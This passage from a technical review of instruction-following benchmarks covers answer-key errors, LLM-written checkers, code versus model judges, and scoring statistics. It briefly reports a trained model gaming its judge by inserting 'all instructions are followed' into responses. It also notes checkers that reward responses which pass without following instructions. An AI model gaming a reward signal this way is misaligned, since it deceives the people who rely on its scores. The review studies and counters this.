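Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. Agreement with the key rises with model strength on the first curve and falls on the second. If the second curve fits the results better, the method flags the item as a possible error.

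The method used results from 114 models on about 21,000 items. It flagged 5% of the items left after removing ties and items on which every model gave the same answer. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of several responses, and in its Precise IF part the method flagged 23 of 112 items, or 21%. Each Precise IF prompt includes a constraint from IFBench, and a program has determined that one of the four responses satisfies it and the other three don't. An error in the program can therefore make the answer key wrong.

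One flagged prompt asks for a grammatical analysis of a sentence and requires the keyword "aside" in the 15th sentence. The response marked correct in the answer key has "aside" in the fifth of its additional notes. A rejected response has a numbered list that jumps from 14 to 16, with the "aside" sentence in between. Land and Bikel count that sentence as the 15th and conclude that the answer key is wrong.

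Their verdict is reasonable, but it relies on the list's numbering, and a sentence splitter could easily produce a different count. The prompt should have banned lists or defined "sentence".

Another flagged prompt requires at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The response marked as correct lists ten words, but only seven qualify. "Deed" and "Mom" are too short, and "Rottor" is a misspelling of "rotor". A program that checked length and reversal but not spelling would accept "Rottor" and still count only eight. One rejected response has eight valid palindromes. None of the four responses has ten, so the item has no correct answer and the key is wrong to mark one as correct.

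Land and Bikel recommend treating the 23 flags as a list for people to review, not as confirmed errors. The method assumes that stronger models judge better, but on constraints they may pick the more fluent response instead. Land and Bikel found Precise IF items where the marked response satisfied the constraint best and the models still chose a smoother one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled the key as wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged items across all the benchmarks. This figure may be too optimistic for Precise IF, where GPT-5.4 mistakenly labelled the palindrome item's key as correct, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

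Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key worked nearly as well as the statistical method. Leaving aside debatable items, 91.5% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys, compared with 95.0% for the statistical method. Items that every model gets wrong are also worth reading. All the models except the specialised reward models disagreed with the key on 27 items, and Land and Bikel judged 22 of these keys wrong and the other five debatable.

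The same approach works for a constraint benchmark, with the checker's verdicts in place of agreement with a key. In CAPITU, an obvious candidate is the punctuation category, where GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 80%, although it scored 100% in five of the other six. The GPT-5 models' failures there were mainly on a constraint that requires quoted text, which most other models had no trouble with. None of the eight disagreements in the audit concerned this constraint, but the sample may not have included those failures.

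In tests on IFEval by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 passed more than 95% of the time on 20 of the 25 constraint types, but only 80.4% of the time when it had to write entirely in capital letters. They suggest that models may not know which tokens contain lowercase letters. Someone should read the failed responses before accepting this explanation, because if they are entirely in capitals, the fault is in the checker.

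### Checkers that a language model writes and repairs

A language model can also do much of the repair work. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a system that starts with responses labelled as passing or failing. A model writes several small sets of Python checks, and the system compares their results with the labels. It then gives the model up to ten false passes and ten false fails from a promising set. The model diagnoses the errors and writes up to three revised versions. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the version that best matches the labels.

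On IFBench, the revisions helped every model tested, but by very different amounts. The F1 score, which measures the match out of 100, falls when a checker passes bad responses or fails good ones. The checks written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 29.4 to 81.5, while those by GPT-5.4 improved only from 28.5 to 42.6.

One repair was to the check for a constraint that requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The first version split the text after each full stop, so it attached the teacup in "I like tea. 🍵 I like cake. 🍰" to the second sentence and failed the response. The final version keeps each emoji with the sentence before it.

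Other rules are still too loose. For a prompt that asks the model to repeat the request with a different first word, the final version requires only 90% of the remaining words to appear somewhere in the response, so it would pass a copy with the words in the wrong order.

The checks also detect constraints by searching the prompt for fixed phrases, such as "in prose format", so they could fail if the prompt is reworded. The Gemini checks still scored 79.5 on responses from a different model, but the prompts were the same.

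The labels came from IFBench's own evaluator rather than from people, which is a bigger problem for auditing. If the evaluator wrongly fails a response, a new checker that passes it gets a lower score, so the system learns to copy the evaluator's mistakes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 test its drafts with the learned checks, which raised its IFBench score from 34.7% to 51.7%. Some of this gain may come from responses that pass the evaluator without following the instructions.

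A benchmark builder who uses such a system for repairs should give it human labels and hold back some prompts for a final test. A person should also read the resulting code, since a reader would quickly notice a rule that ignores word order.

### Small errors near the top of the scale

A low error rate may hardly matter when models are weak, but it can account for most of the recorded failures when they are strong. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 2% of the responses that satisfy a constraint and never gives a false pass:

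| Responses that satisfy the constraint | Reported score | False fails as a share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% | 2% |
| 80% | 78.4% | 7% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 28% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 66% |

A perfect model would score only 98% with this checker. For the model in the last row, about two thirds of the apparent failures are checker errors.

The checker's error rates depend on how a model writes, so its errors can change the ranking of models. If the rates were the same for every model, the ranking would still be right, and differences between models would be multiplied by *s* − *f*, or 0.98 in this example. Suppose model A satisfies the constraint 99% of the time but often uses headings, which cause the checker to fail 2% of its good responses. Model B satisfies the constraint 98% of the time and writes plain paragraphs, so the checker fails only 0.5% of its good responses.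 The reported scores are 97.0% for A and 97.5% for B, which puts the worse model first.

False fails are easy to look for when a model fails so few prompts. One person could check GPT-5's roughly 22 failures on IFEval in a day. Any false passes would be among the other 519 prompts, and an auditor would have to read more than half of those to find out whether the false-pass rate is below 1%.

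## Choosing between code and a language model as judge

Many prompts combine requirements that code can check with ones it can't, such as a friendly tone. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide which to check with code and which to leave to an LLM judge. The evidence mostly favours code for counts and exact wording, and a judge for meaning. But judges, especially weaker ones, pass many responses that break a rule.

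### Splitting an instruction into yes/no questions

A judge can simply give each response a score out of ten, but the score won't show which requirement the response missed. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split each instruction into questions with yes or no answers instead. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Each review has to begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number. This gives eight questions:

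| Question | Could a program answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the text include hotel reviews? | No |
| Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? | Yes, by counting the numbered labels |
| Is each review one sentence long? | Yes, with a sentence splitter |
| Are five positive and five negative? | No |
| Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number? | Yes |
| Does a summary follow the reviews? | Only that some text follows them |
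| Is the summary two sentences long? | Yes, after locating the summary |
| Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | No |

InFoBench has GPT-4 answer all eight, although code could handle about half. The full benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions.

Splitting the instruction also helps human raters agree. Three experts rated five models' responses to 50 instructions, first on a scale of 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues used kappa to measure how much the experts agreed on which of two responses was better. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.28 with the scale and 0.53 with the questions, so the experts still disagreed fairly often.

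The researchers then tried cheaper raters on the same responses, with the experts' majority vote as the correct answer:

| Raters | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 100% by definition | $1,416.00 | 24 hours |
| Crowd workers | 84% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 89% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

As a judge, GPT-4 was clearly the best value, but 11% of its verdicts were wrong. In the full results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.7% and Claude 2.1 scored 86.4%. Judge errors could easily create or reverse this 0.3-point gap.

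*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Programs check the tasks with definite answers, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones. GPT-4 is given every version of the instruction, identifies the constraint added at each step, and judges whether the response meets it.

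In a test on 100 cases, this judge agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 79% without the earlier versions of the instruction, and to 67% when the judge gave an overall quality score and anything above 5 out of 10 counted as a pass. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because the judge was compared with a majority vote, which evens out some of the individual experts' mistakes.

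### Expert-written rubrics

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses longer checklists, or rubrics, for more complicated conversations. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Many prompts depend on earlier turns of the conversation or on a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

One rubric is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include listing five to eight hikes, sorting them from shortest to longest, putting each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and replacing two trails from the previous reply. In a sample evaluation, the human annotator judged that the response met six of the criteria but failed the one on headers, which were bold but not italic or underlined.

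AdvancedIF uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. A response passes only if the judge accepts every criterion, so small error rates add up. For a response with seven criteria, a judge with 95% accuracy on each and independent errors would get all seven right only about 70% of the time.

He and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well judges matched human labels. The score was 0.723 for o3-mini and 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Training Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts for each criterion raised its score to 0.728. The training used about 5,000 prompts in a first stage and about 14,000 in a second. A team with that many labels can therefore get a much better judge without switching models.

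### Adding rules to a judge

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions. When a program can answer a question, a language model first extracts the relevant part of the response and the program then checks it. For the hotel reviews, the model would extract the summary and the program would count its sentences. A program that counted the sentences in the whole response would include the reviews. But if the model extracts one sentence too many, the program will count that sentence too.

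The researchers compared three methods with human verdicts on responses to 200 instructions, using GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Questions a program can check | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and rules | 95.4% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| One overall score for the response | 62.0% | 77.8% | 75.2% |

Rules improved agreement by 13 points on the questions they covered. Those questions were only 17% of the total, so overall agreement rose by about two points. A benchmark that mostly tests counts and formats would gain much more.

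ComplexBench also accounts for *dependencies* between questions. One instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. For the Mona Lisa, the correct language is Chinese. A model that answers in English has followed the wrong branch, so it also fails every question that depends on choosing the right one. The same applies when a later task builds on an earlier one.

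With dependencies, the automatic scores agreed with human comparisons of two responses 61.4% of the time, up from 57.4%. But a single mistake by the judge can then fail several questions at once.

The dependency rule also makes ComplexBench scores hard to compare with those of other benchmarks. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval and 69.8% on ComplexBench. The dependency rule, the harder instructions and the judge's errors may all contribute to this gap.

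### Comparing code, a judge and both

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares checking by code alone, by a judge alone and by both together. Its test set, IFBench, comes from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) and is not the benchmark of the same name by Pyatkin and colleagues. It has 444 instructions, each with one response that satisfies every constraint and one that violates at least one. The checking method has to pick the first.

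Peng and colleagues call length, format and keyword constraints *hard*, because simple rules can check them. Style and content constraints are *soft*. For the code-only method, a language model wrote a program for each constraint. The judges were QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is not one. The percentages are the share of pairs in which the method chose correctly:

| Method | Only hard constraints violated | Only soft constraints violated | All pairs |
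|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these results are below the 50% that guessing would achieve, probably because ties count as errors. Code will often produce a tie when, for example, two responses differ only in style.

The comparison strongly supports using both methods. Code was about twice as accurate as the judge, QwQ-32B, on hard constraints, where the judge did especially badly on length and keywords. On soft constraints, the judge was more than three times as accurate as code. The combination still chose wrongly or failed to choose in 42% of pairs, so it is not reliable enough to decide individual cases without human review.

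Peng and colleagues also used these methods to reward an open model, TULU 3 SFT, during training. When code and the judge together supplied the reward, the trained model satisfied every constraint in 84.5% of IFEval's prompts, compared with 81.7% when the judge checked everything and 74.7% when only code was used. The code-only method ignored soft constraints, which made up about 78% of those in the training data, so its lower score doesn't show that code gave worse verdicts.

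Rewards rose faster with a judge alone than with code alone, possibly because the judge was easier to exploit. He and colleagues saw such exploitation in their own training experiments, where the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving higher rewards. They fixed the problem with two extra criteria, one against self-evaluation and one against unfinished responses. Such statements affect a code-based word count only by adding words to the response.

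Using a language model as judge also slows training. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, the judge, QwQ-32B, ran on eight high-end processors and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. The researchers then trained a smaller judge on QwQ-32B's verdicts. It took 120 seconds per batch on a single processor, but the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% when QwQ-32B was the judge.

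### Translating instructions into logical conditions

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automated the choice between code and judge. Their system, NSVIF, turns an instruction into a logical formula and checks each part separately. Suppose the instruction is "Describe this painting in at most 60 words. Write in English if it shows an animal, and otherwise in Chinese." The formula could be:

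```
w ∧ (a → e) ∧ (¬a → c)
```

Here *w* means that the response has at most 60 words, *a* that the painting shows an animal, *e* that the response is in English and *c* that it is in Chinese. The arrow means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". The system works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes the formula.
2. It decides whether each constraint needs code or a judge.
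3. It writes a Python program for each constraint that needs code and a short prompt for each one that needs a judge.
4. After these checks have run, Z3, a program for solving logical formulas, combines the results.

Suppose the response describes the Mona Lisa in 55 English words. It meets the word limit, and it satisfies the rule for paintings with animals because that rule doesn't apply here. It fails the last condition because it should have been in Chinese. NSVIF rejects the response and identifies the broken constraint.

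To test the system, the researchers built VIFBench, a set of 820 English writing samples. Of these, 391 satisfy their instructions and 429 violate them. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 doing all the language-model work. The percentages are shares of the violating or satisfying samples, calculated from the published counts:

| Method | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge with two examples | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
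| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| Full NSVIF, with code and a judge | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The simple judge passed four out of five responses that should have failed. These 347 false passes are 42% of all 820 samples. Su and colleagues say the reference methods have high rates of false passes or false fails, "around 10%", which understates the simple judge's rate.

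Changing the prompt turned a judge that passed almost everything into one that failed nearly half of the good responses. So scores from two judge-based benchmarks may not be comparable, even if both use the same model as judge.

GPT-4.1 had particular trouble with word limits because it tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. Writing code for such constraints reduced NSVIF's total errors from 130 to 41. VIFBench is a favourable test for code, though, because eight of its ten constraint types are suited to code and only topic and tone need a language model as judge.

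In all 23 of the full system's remaining false passes, GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checking program, so the program checked the wrong text. Reading the saved response from a file should prevent this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 were wrong judgements about topic or tone. In four others, the generated code kept failing and the judge that replaced it made a mistake.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, its F1 score was only 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the simple judge. The model misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. It sometimes classified a constraint on topic as one that code could check, and wrote a program that only searched for a word such as "education".

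A benchmark with a fixed list of constraint types can avoid this problem, because a person can decide once whether code or a judge should check each type. Automatic routing is more useful for prompts that nobody has seen in advance, such as those from users of a live service.

### Why judges miss violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of judges. It has 842 instructions, averaging just over five constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. For instructions that came with a checking program, the researchers used the program's results. For the others, two annotators judged each response independently, and a third person made spot checks and helped resolve disagreements.

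Kappa was 0.67 in the first round of annotation and 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking. A different group of people then judged the same responses to provide a human baseline. The researchers calculated F1 scores separately for satisfied and violated constraints. The F1 score for violations is high only if the judge finds most of them and rarely reports one that isn't there.

| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
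|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The columns differ partly because violations were less common, with 74.6% of constraints satisfied. If a judge checked 746 satisfied constraints and 254 violated ones, and misjudged 60 of each, its F1 score would be 0.92 on the satisfied constraints and 0.76 on the violated ones. These figures are close to the human results, so the humans may have been only slightly too lenient.

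Weaker judges seem to pass violated constraints more often than they fail satisfied ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.882 on satisfied constraints and 0.496 on violated ones. If it had made equal numbers of the two mistakes, the second score would have been about 0.65. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 on satisfied constraints and zero on violated ones. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than that on satisfied constraints, though it found some violations.

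Violations are also hard to see because a response that breaks a rule often follows it nearly everywhere. An essay that should be entirely in lower case might contain one capital letter, and a judge that relies on a general impression instead of checking every word will pass it. Wen and colleagues found that judges in IF-RewardBench had more difficulty ranking responses from stronger models, perhaps because those responses were better and more alike. Judging is therefore likely to get harder as the models under test improve.

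Judges in IF-RewardBench did better on numerical and format constraints than on style and situation constraints, such as playing a role. This seems to conflict with VerIF, where judges did worse on hard constraints than on soft ones, but the tasks differ. IF-RewardBench gave its judges a checklist and included stronger models, and checking for "three arguments" is much easier than checking for 450 words. Even if modern judges are better at checking numbers than tone, code may still check numbers better than they do.

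A language model judges more accurately when it reasons before answering. IF-RewardBench measures how well a judge's ranking of several responses matches the correct ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. The open model GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 with reasoning and 0.284 without it. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised its score to 0.484, and further votes brought no improvement. For another model, Qwen-3-32B, voting raised the score only from 0.285 to about 0.30. Because the gain varies by model, majority voting is worth testing on a small sample first.

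### Newer judges and judges that write code

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the strongest judges in these tests. Better models have appeared since and will probably miss fewer violations, but they still make mistakes. GPT-5.4, for instance, misjudged the palindrome item described earlier.

Language model judges have particular trouble with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026) tests whether judges can tell how coding agents behaved. Three people labelled each of 200 cases. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed well with the human labels on three criteria, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment. The models struggled to judge instruction following, which required them to track every action through a long log and work out the combined result.

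Models also differ in how consistently they apply a concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether their own output had it. In one test involving a correct answer with a faulty explanation, GPT-4o always agreed with itself, while GPT-5 agreed with itself no more often than chance. In a separate medical test, the more consistent models tended to make more mistakes. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may therefore be repeating the same error.

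A language model judge that can write and run code can count words exactly, which removes one of its main disadvantages. But the code has to define what counts as a word, and that definition may differ between runs. It is better to have the model write the code once, have a person review it, and use the same program for every response.

Researchers have begun to apply this idea to tasks that once seemed to need a judge. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (November 2026) has a language model write grading programs once for each search topic. The programs then rate every document's relevance cheaply and give the same ratings each time. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) has models write programs that choose the better of two responses. Neither approach targets text constraints, and a program can still rate a document as relevant just because it contains a keyword, as one written by GPT-4o mini did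 with "education".

### Assigning constraints to a method

Code is the better default when both the rule and the text it covers are clear, because it takes little compute and gives the same result each time. Its errors, such as those in the hand-written checkers described earlier, are also easier to trace and repair. But code doesn't interpret meaning. If the user wanted the title left out of the word count, code will still count it unless someone has written a rule for titles.

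A language model judge can often work out both, and it can recognise a requirement in many wordings. However, its verdicts may change with the prompt or the model version, and the provider may withdraw the model. Judges can also favour a response because of where it appears, so *Codifying the Judge* puts the two responses in random order before a model chooses between them. A benchmark that uses a judge should publish the exact model version and prompt, and its audit should include plenty of real violations.

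Many instructions need both methods. "End with a two-sentence summary of the reviews" requires a model to find the summary, code to count its sentences, and a judge to decide whether it reflects the reviews. Rating a response's overall quality is a different task and shouldn't replace separate verdicts on the constraints.

| Constraint | Better method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words, sentences or characters in the whole response | Code | Counts a heading or splits a contraction |
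| Required or forbidden words | Code | Finds the word inside a longer one or misses an inflected form |
| Valid JSON with certain fields | Code | Fails a correct object because of an introductory sentence |
| Length of one part, such as a summary | A model extracts the part and code counts | The model extracts too much or too little |
| Items sorted by time, price or date | A model extracts the values and code compares them | The model misreads a value |
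| Topic or required content | Judge | Accepts a passing mention |
| Tone, style or role | Judge, with regular human checks | Overlooks one sentence that breaks the style |
| Factual condition, such as films released before 1990 | Code with a reliable database, or a judge that can look facts up | The database lacks a title, or the judge accepts a plausible but wrong date |
| "If A, do B, otherwise do C" | A judge decides A, and code or a judge checks the result | A wrong decision about A makes the later verdicts wrong |
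| Rules about an agent's actions | Code for actions that leave a clear record, a judge for the rest | The judge loses track in a long log |

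## Turning passes and fails into a score that can be compared

A checker or judge rules on every constraint, and the same verdicts can produce several different scores depending on how they are combined. A model's score also depends on which prompts the benchmark contains and how they are worded.

### Counting constraints or counting prompts

*Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of individual constraints that a model's responses satisfy. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint. Suppose each prompt has three constraints and a model satisfies each one 90% of the time, so its instruction-level accuracy is 90%. If its failures are independent, its prompt-level accuracy is 72.9% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

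Failures that tend to occur together raise prompt-level accuracy, because they spoil fewer prompts. The two measures can therefore rank models differently. Here two models each answer ten prompts with three constraints per prompt:

| Model | Failed constraints | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, all in the same two prompts | 80% | 80% |
| B | 4, in four different prompts | 87% | 60% |

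Prompt-level accuracy is the better main score to report for most purposes, since a user who sets three conditions usually wants all three met. Instruction-level accuracy is more useful for finding which constraint types a model struggles with. It also gives more weight to prompts with more constraints.

The gap between instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy can be large even on IFEval, which averages only about one and a half constraints per prompt. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a paper on a new model design, reports 45.4% at instruction level and 34.9% at prompt level for one of its comparison models, both under strict scoring. Each level can also be scored loosely, so a single run of IFEval gives four scores, and "IFEval accuracy" alone could refer to any of them.

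Multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints gives only a rough estimate of prompt-level accuracy. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put one to three of IFBench's constraints into conversations of four to ten user turns and checked the final response. With three constraints, most models' pass rates were about a third of their rates with one, whether that single-constraint rate was 16% or 41%. If failures were independent, a model with a 41% pass rate per constraint would satisfy all three only 7% of the time, about a sixth of its single-constraint rate.

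Task selection may explain part of this. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which probably removed many of the hardest combinations.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a small sample of all the prompts its builders could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin for a prompt-level score is:

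```
margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)
```

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of prompts. The margin is about ±5.7 percentage points for a score of 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts, and about ±1.7 points for GPT-5's 95.9% on IFEval's 541 prompts.

Some researchers use only part of a benchmark to save money. *InstructReplay* (2026), a paper on retraining models without damaging their other abilities, uses the first 120 prompts of IFEval. This roughly doubles the margin:

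| Number of prompts | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | ±8.9 | ±7.2 | ±3.9 |
| 300 (IFBench) | ±5.7 | ±4.5 | ±2.5 |
| 541 (IFEval) | ±4.2 | ±3.4 | ±1.8 |
| 1,245 (ComplexIF's program-checked tasks) | ±2.8 | ±2.2 | ±1.2 |

The formula doesn't work for instruction-level accuracy if *n* is the number of constraints, because constraints in the same prompt apply to the same response and often fail together. A better method, called a *bootstrap*, is to draw 541 prompts at random from the 541, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the margin.

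When two models answer the same prompts, their separate margins are a poor guide to the difference between them. Prompts that both models pass or both fail have no effect on the difference. What matters is how many prompts only one of them passes. If *b* is the number that only the first model passes and *c* the number that only the second passes, the margin of the difference is:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n
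```

The new text-generation method in the first section beat the ordinary one by 12 prompts on IFEval. That result could mean very different things:

| Only the new method passes | Only the old method passes | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2.2 points | ±1.9 |
| 60 | 48 | 2.2 points | ±3.8 |

The improvement is probably real in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second. Readers can tell which case they are looking at only if the researchers publish the pass or fail result for every prompt.

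A model that generates text with some randomness can also pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies averaging IFBench results over five runs. This removes much of the run-to-run variation, but every run uses the same prompts, so the margin of error from sampling the prompts remains. The site uses 294 prompts, which gives its leading score of 83.3% a margin of about ±4.3 points. The top model leads the next two by 0.4 points, or about one prompt.

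Run-to-run variation can be much larger on a small test. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes 57 new prompts with mostly the same constraint types as IFEval. The team ran each model four times. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort averaged 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs. GPT-4.1 averaged 47.5% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so it could easily have scored 38% or 57% on a single run.

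Repeating a test doesn't reveal systematic errors. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model, scored 3.5% on the 57 prompts in all four runs, but 93.7% on the team's multi-turn prompts. A fault in extracting or checking its answers seems more likely than an inability to follow instructions, and a margin of error wouldn't account for such a fault.

### The same limit in different words

Most benchmarks express each constraint in only one or a few ways. In WISE, Zhan and colleagues kept the tasks, the limits and the word counter the same and changed only the wording. They tested up to 13 models, with three answers to each of the 100 questions for every wording. The table gives the share of answers with exactly the right number of words, averaged over the 11 models in their main analysis. They tested ten wordings in two experiments, and used two of the wordings in both:

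| Instruction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | | 36.9% |
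| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words." | | 34.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N." | | 25.2% |
| "Use no word count except N." | | 18.7% |

Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because models did as well with "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" as with the plain instruction. Scores for the instructions that kept the phrase "exactly N words" were all within four points of one another. In the test of positive wordings described earlier, moving the number to the end of the sentence lowered scores by 18.2 points, almost as much as the 21.1 points by which "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered the same nine models' scores.

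Models also reacted very differently. With that "avoid" instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 only fell from 82.3% to 79.0%. But with "Use no word count except N", Opus fell to 24.0% and dropped from first place to fifth.

That last wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs, compared with the plain instruction. Some reversals would happen anyway, because several models had similar scores. Going by Zhan and colleagues' scores for each model, five of 55 pairs, or 9%, reversed between the two experiments that used the plain instruction. The 24.1% is well above this, but "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed only 7.4% of pairs, so that wording may not have changed the ranking at all.

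Unclear wording seems unlikely to explain drops of 20 or 30 points on the odd instructions, though the evidence comes from only five people. The researchers asked them whether each of six wordings required exactly N words, for four different values of N. All five always answered yes for both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models scored 12.2 points lower on the second. At least 90% of the answers were yes for every other wording, including "Use no word count except N".

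Wording also affected other constraints. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, 77.4% of answers complied with the positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. Most of the additional failures under the negative wordings left out the keyword, perhaps because the models took the instruction as a ban on the word. Wording had less effect on a required length of 8 to 12 words, where 89.4% of answers complied with the positive instruction and 80.6% with the "avoid" instruction.

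For JSON, the result was the opposite. Average compliance rose from 13.1% with the positive instruction to 20.6% with "avoid". But the average rose only because of GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%. The average of the other five models fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%. The JSON test therefore shows that one model was sensitive to the wording, but it's weak evidence that "avoid" generally helps with JSON.

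Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the average and worst scores across a stated set of wordings, along with the gap between them. The average is probably more useful, because the worst score depends on which wordings the researchers thought of, and few users would write "Use no word count except N". The drop in score from moving the number within the instruction is a more serious problem, because "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" is an ordinary sentence that another benchmark might well use.

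### Passing ten related prompts

Users also change the details of a request, as well as its wording. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test whether models can cope with both. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts they had a language model write nine related ones:

- Three express the same request and constraints in different words.
- Three add another constraint, which the checker ignores.
- Three change a value or the task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words".

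A model gets credit for an item only if it passes the original prompt and all nine related prompts. GPT-5 scored 78.4% by this measure, compared with 95.9% on the original prompts. Its score fell by 17.5 percentage points, or 18.3% of the original score. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 61.8% of its original score.

Part of this fall is unavoidable, because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in fewer items. To separate the effect of repetition from that of varied prompts, Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times:

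| Model | Original prompt once | Same prompt, all ten attempts pass | Ten related prompts, all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repeating the prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 6.5 points, and varying it lowered the score by another 14.6. The three Qwen models' scores fell more from repetition than from variation. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the researchers used random sampling for the repeated prompts and always took the model's most probable next token for the varied ones.

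The related prompts can also be harder than the originals. "Around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400", which a model can meet by writing a long answer. An added constraint gives the model more to plan even if nobody checks it. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of items with only the original and the three reworded prompts, and 86.5% with the three that added a constraint. The drop to 78.4% therefore reflects harder prompts as well as sensitivity to phrasing.

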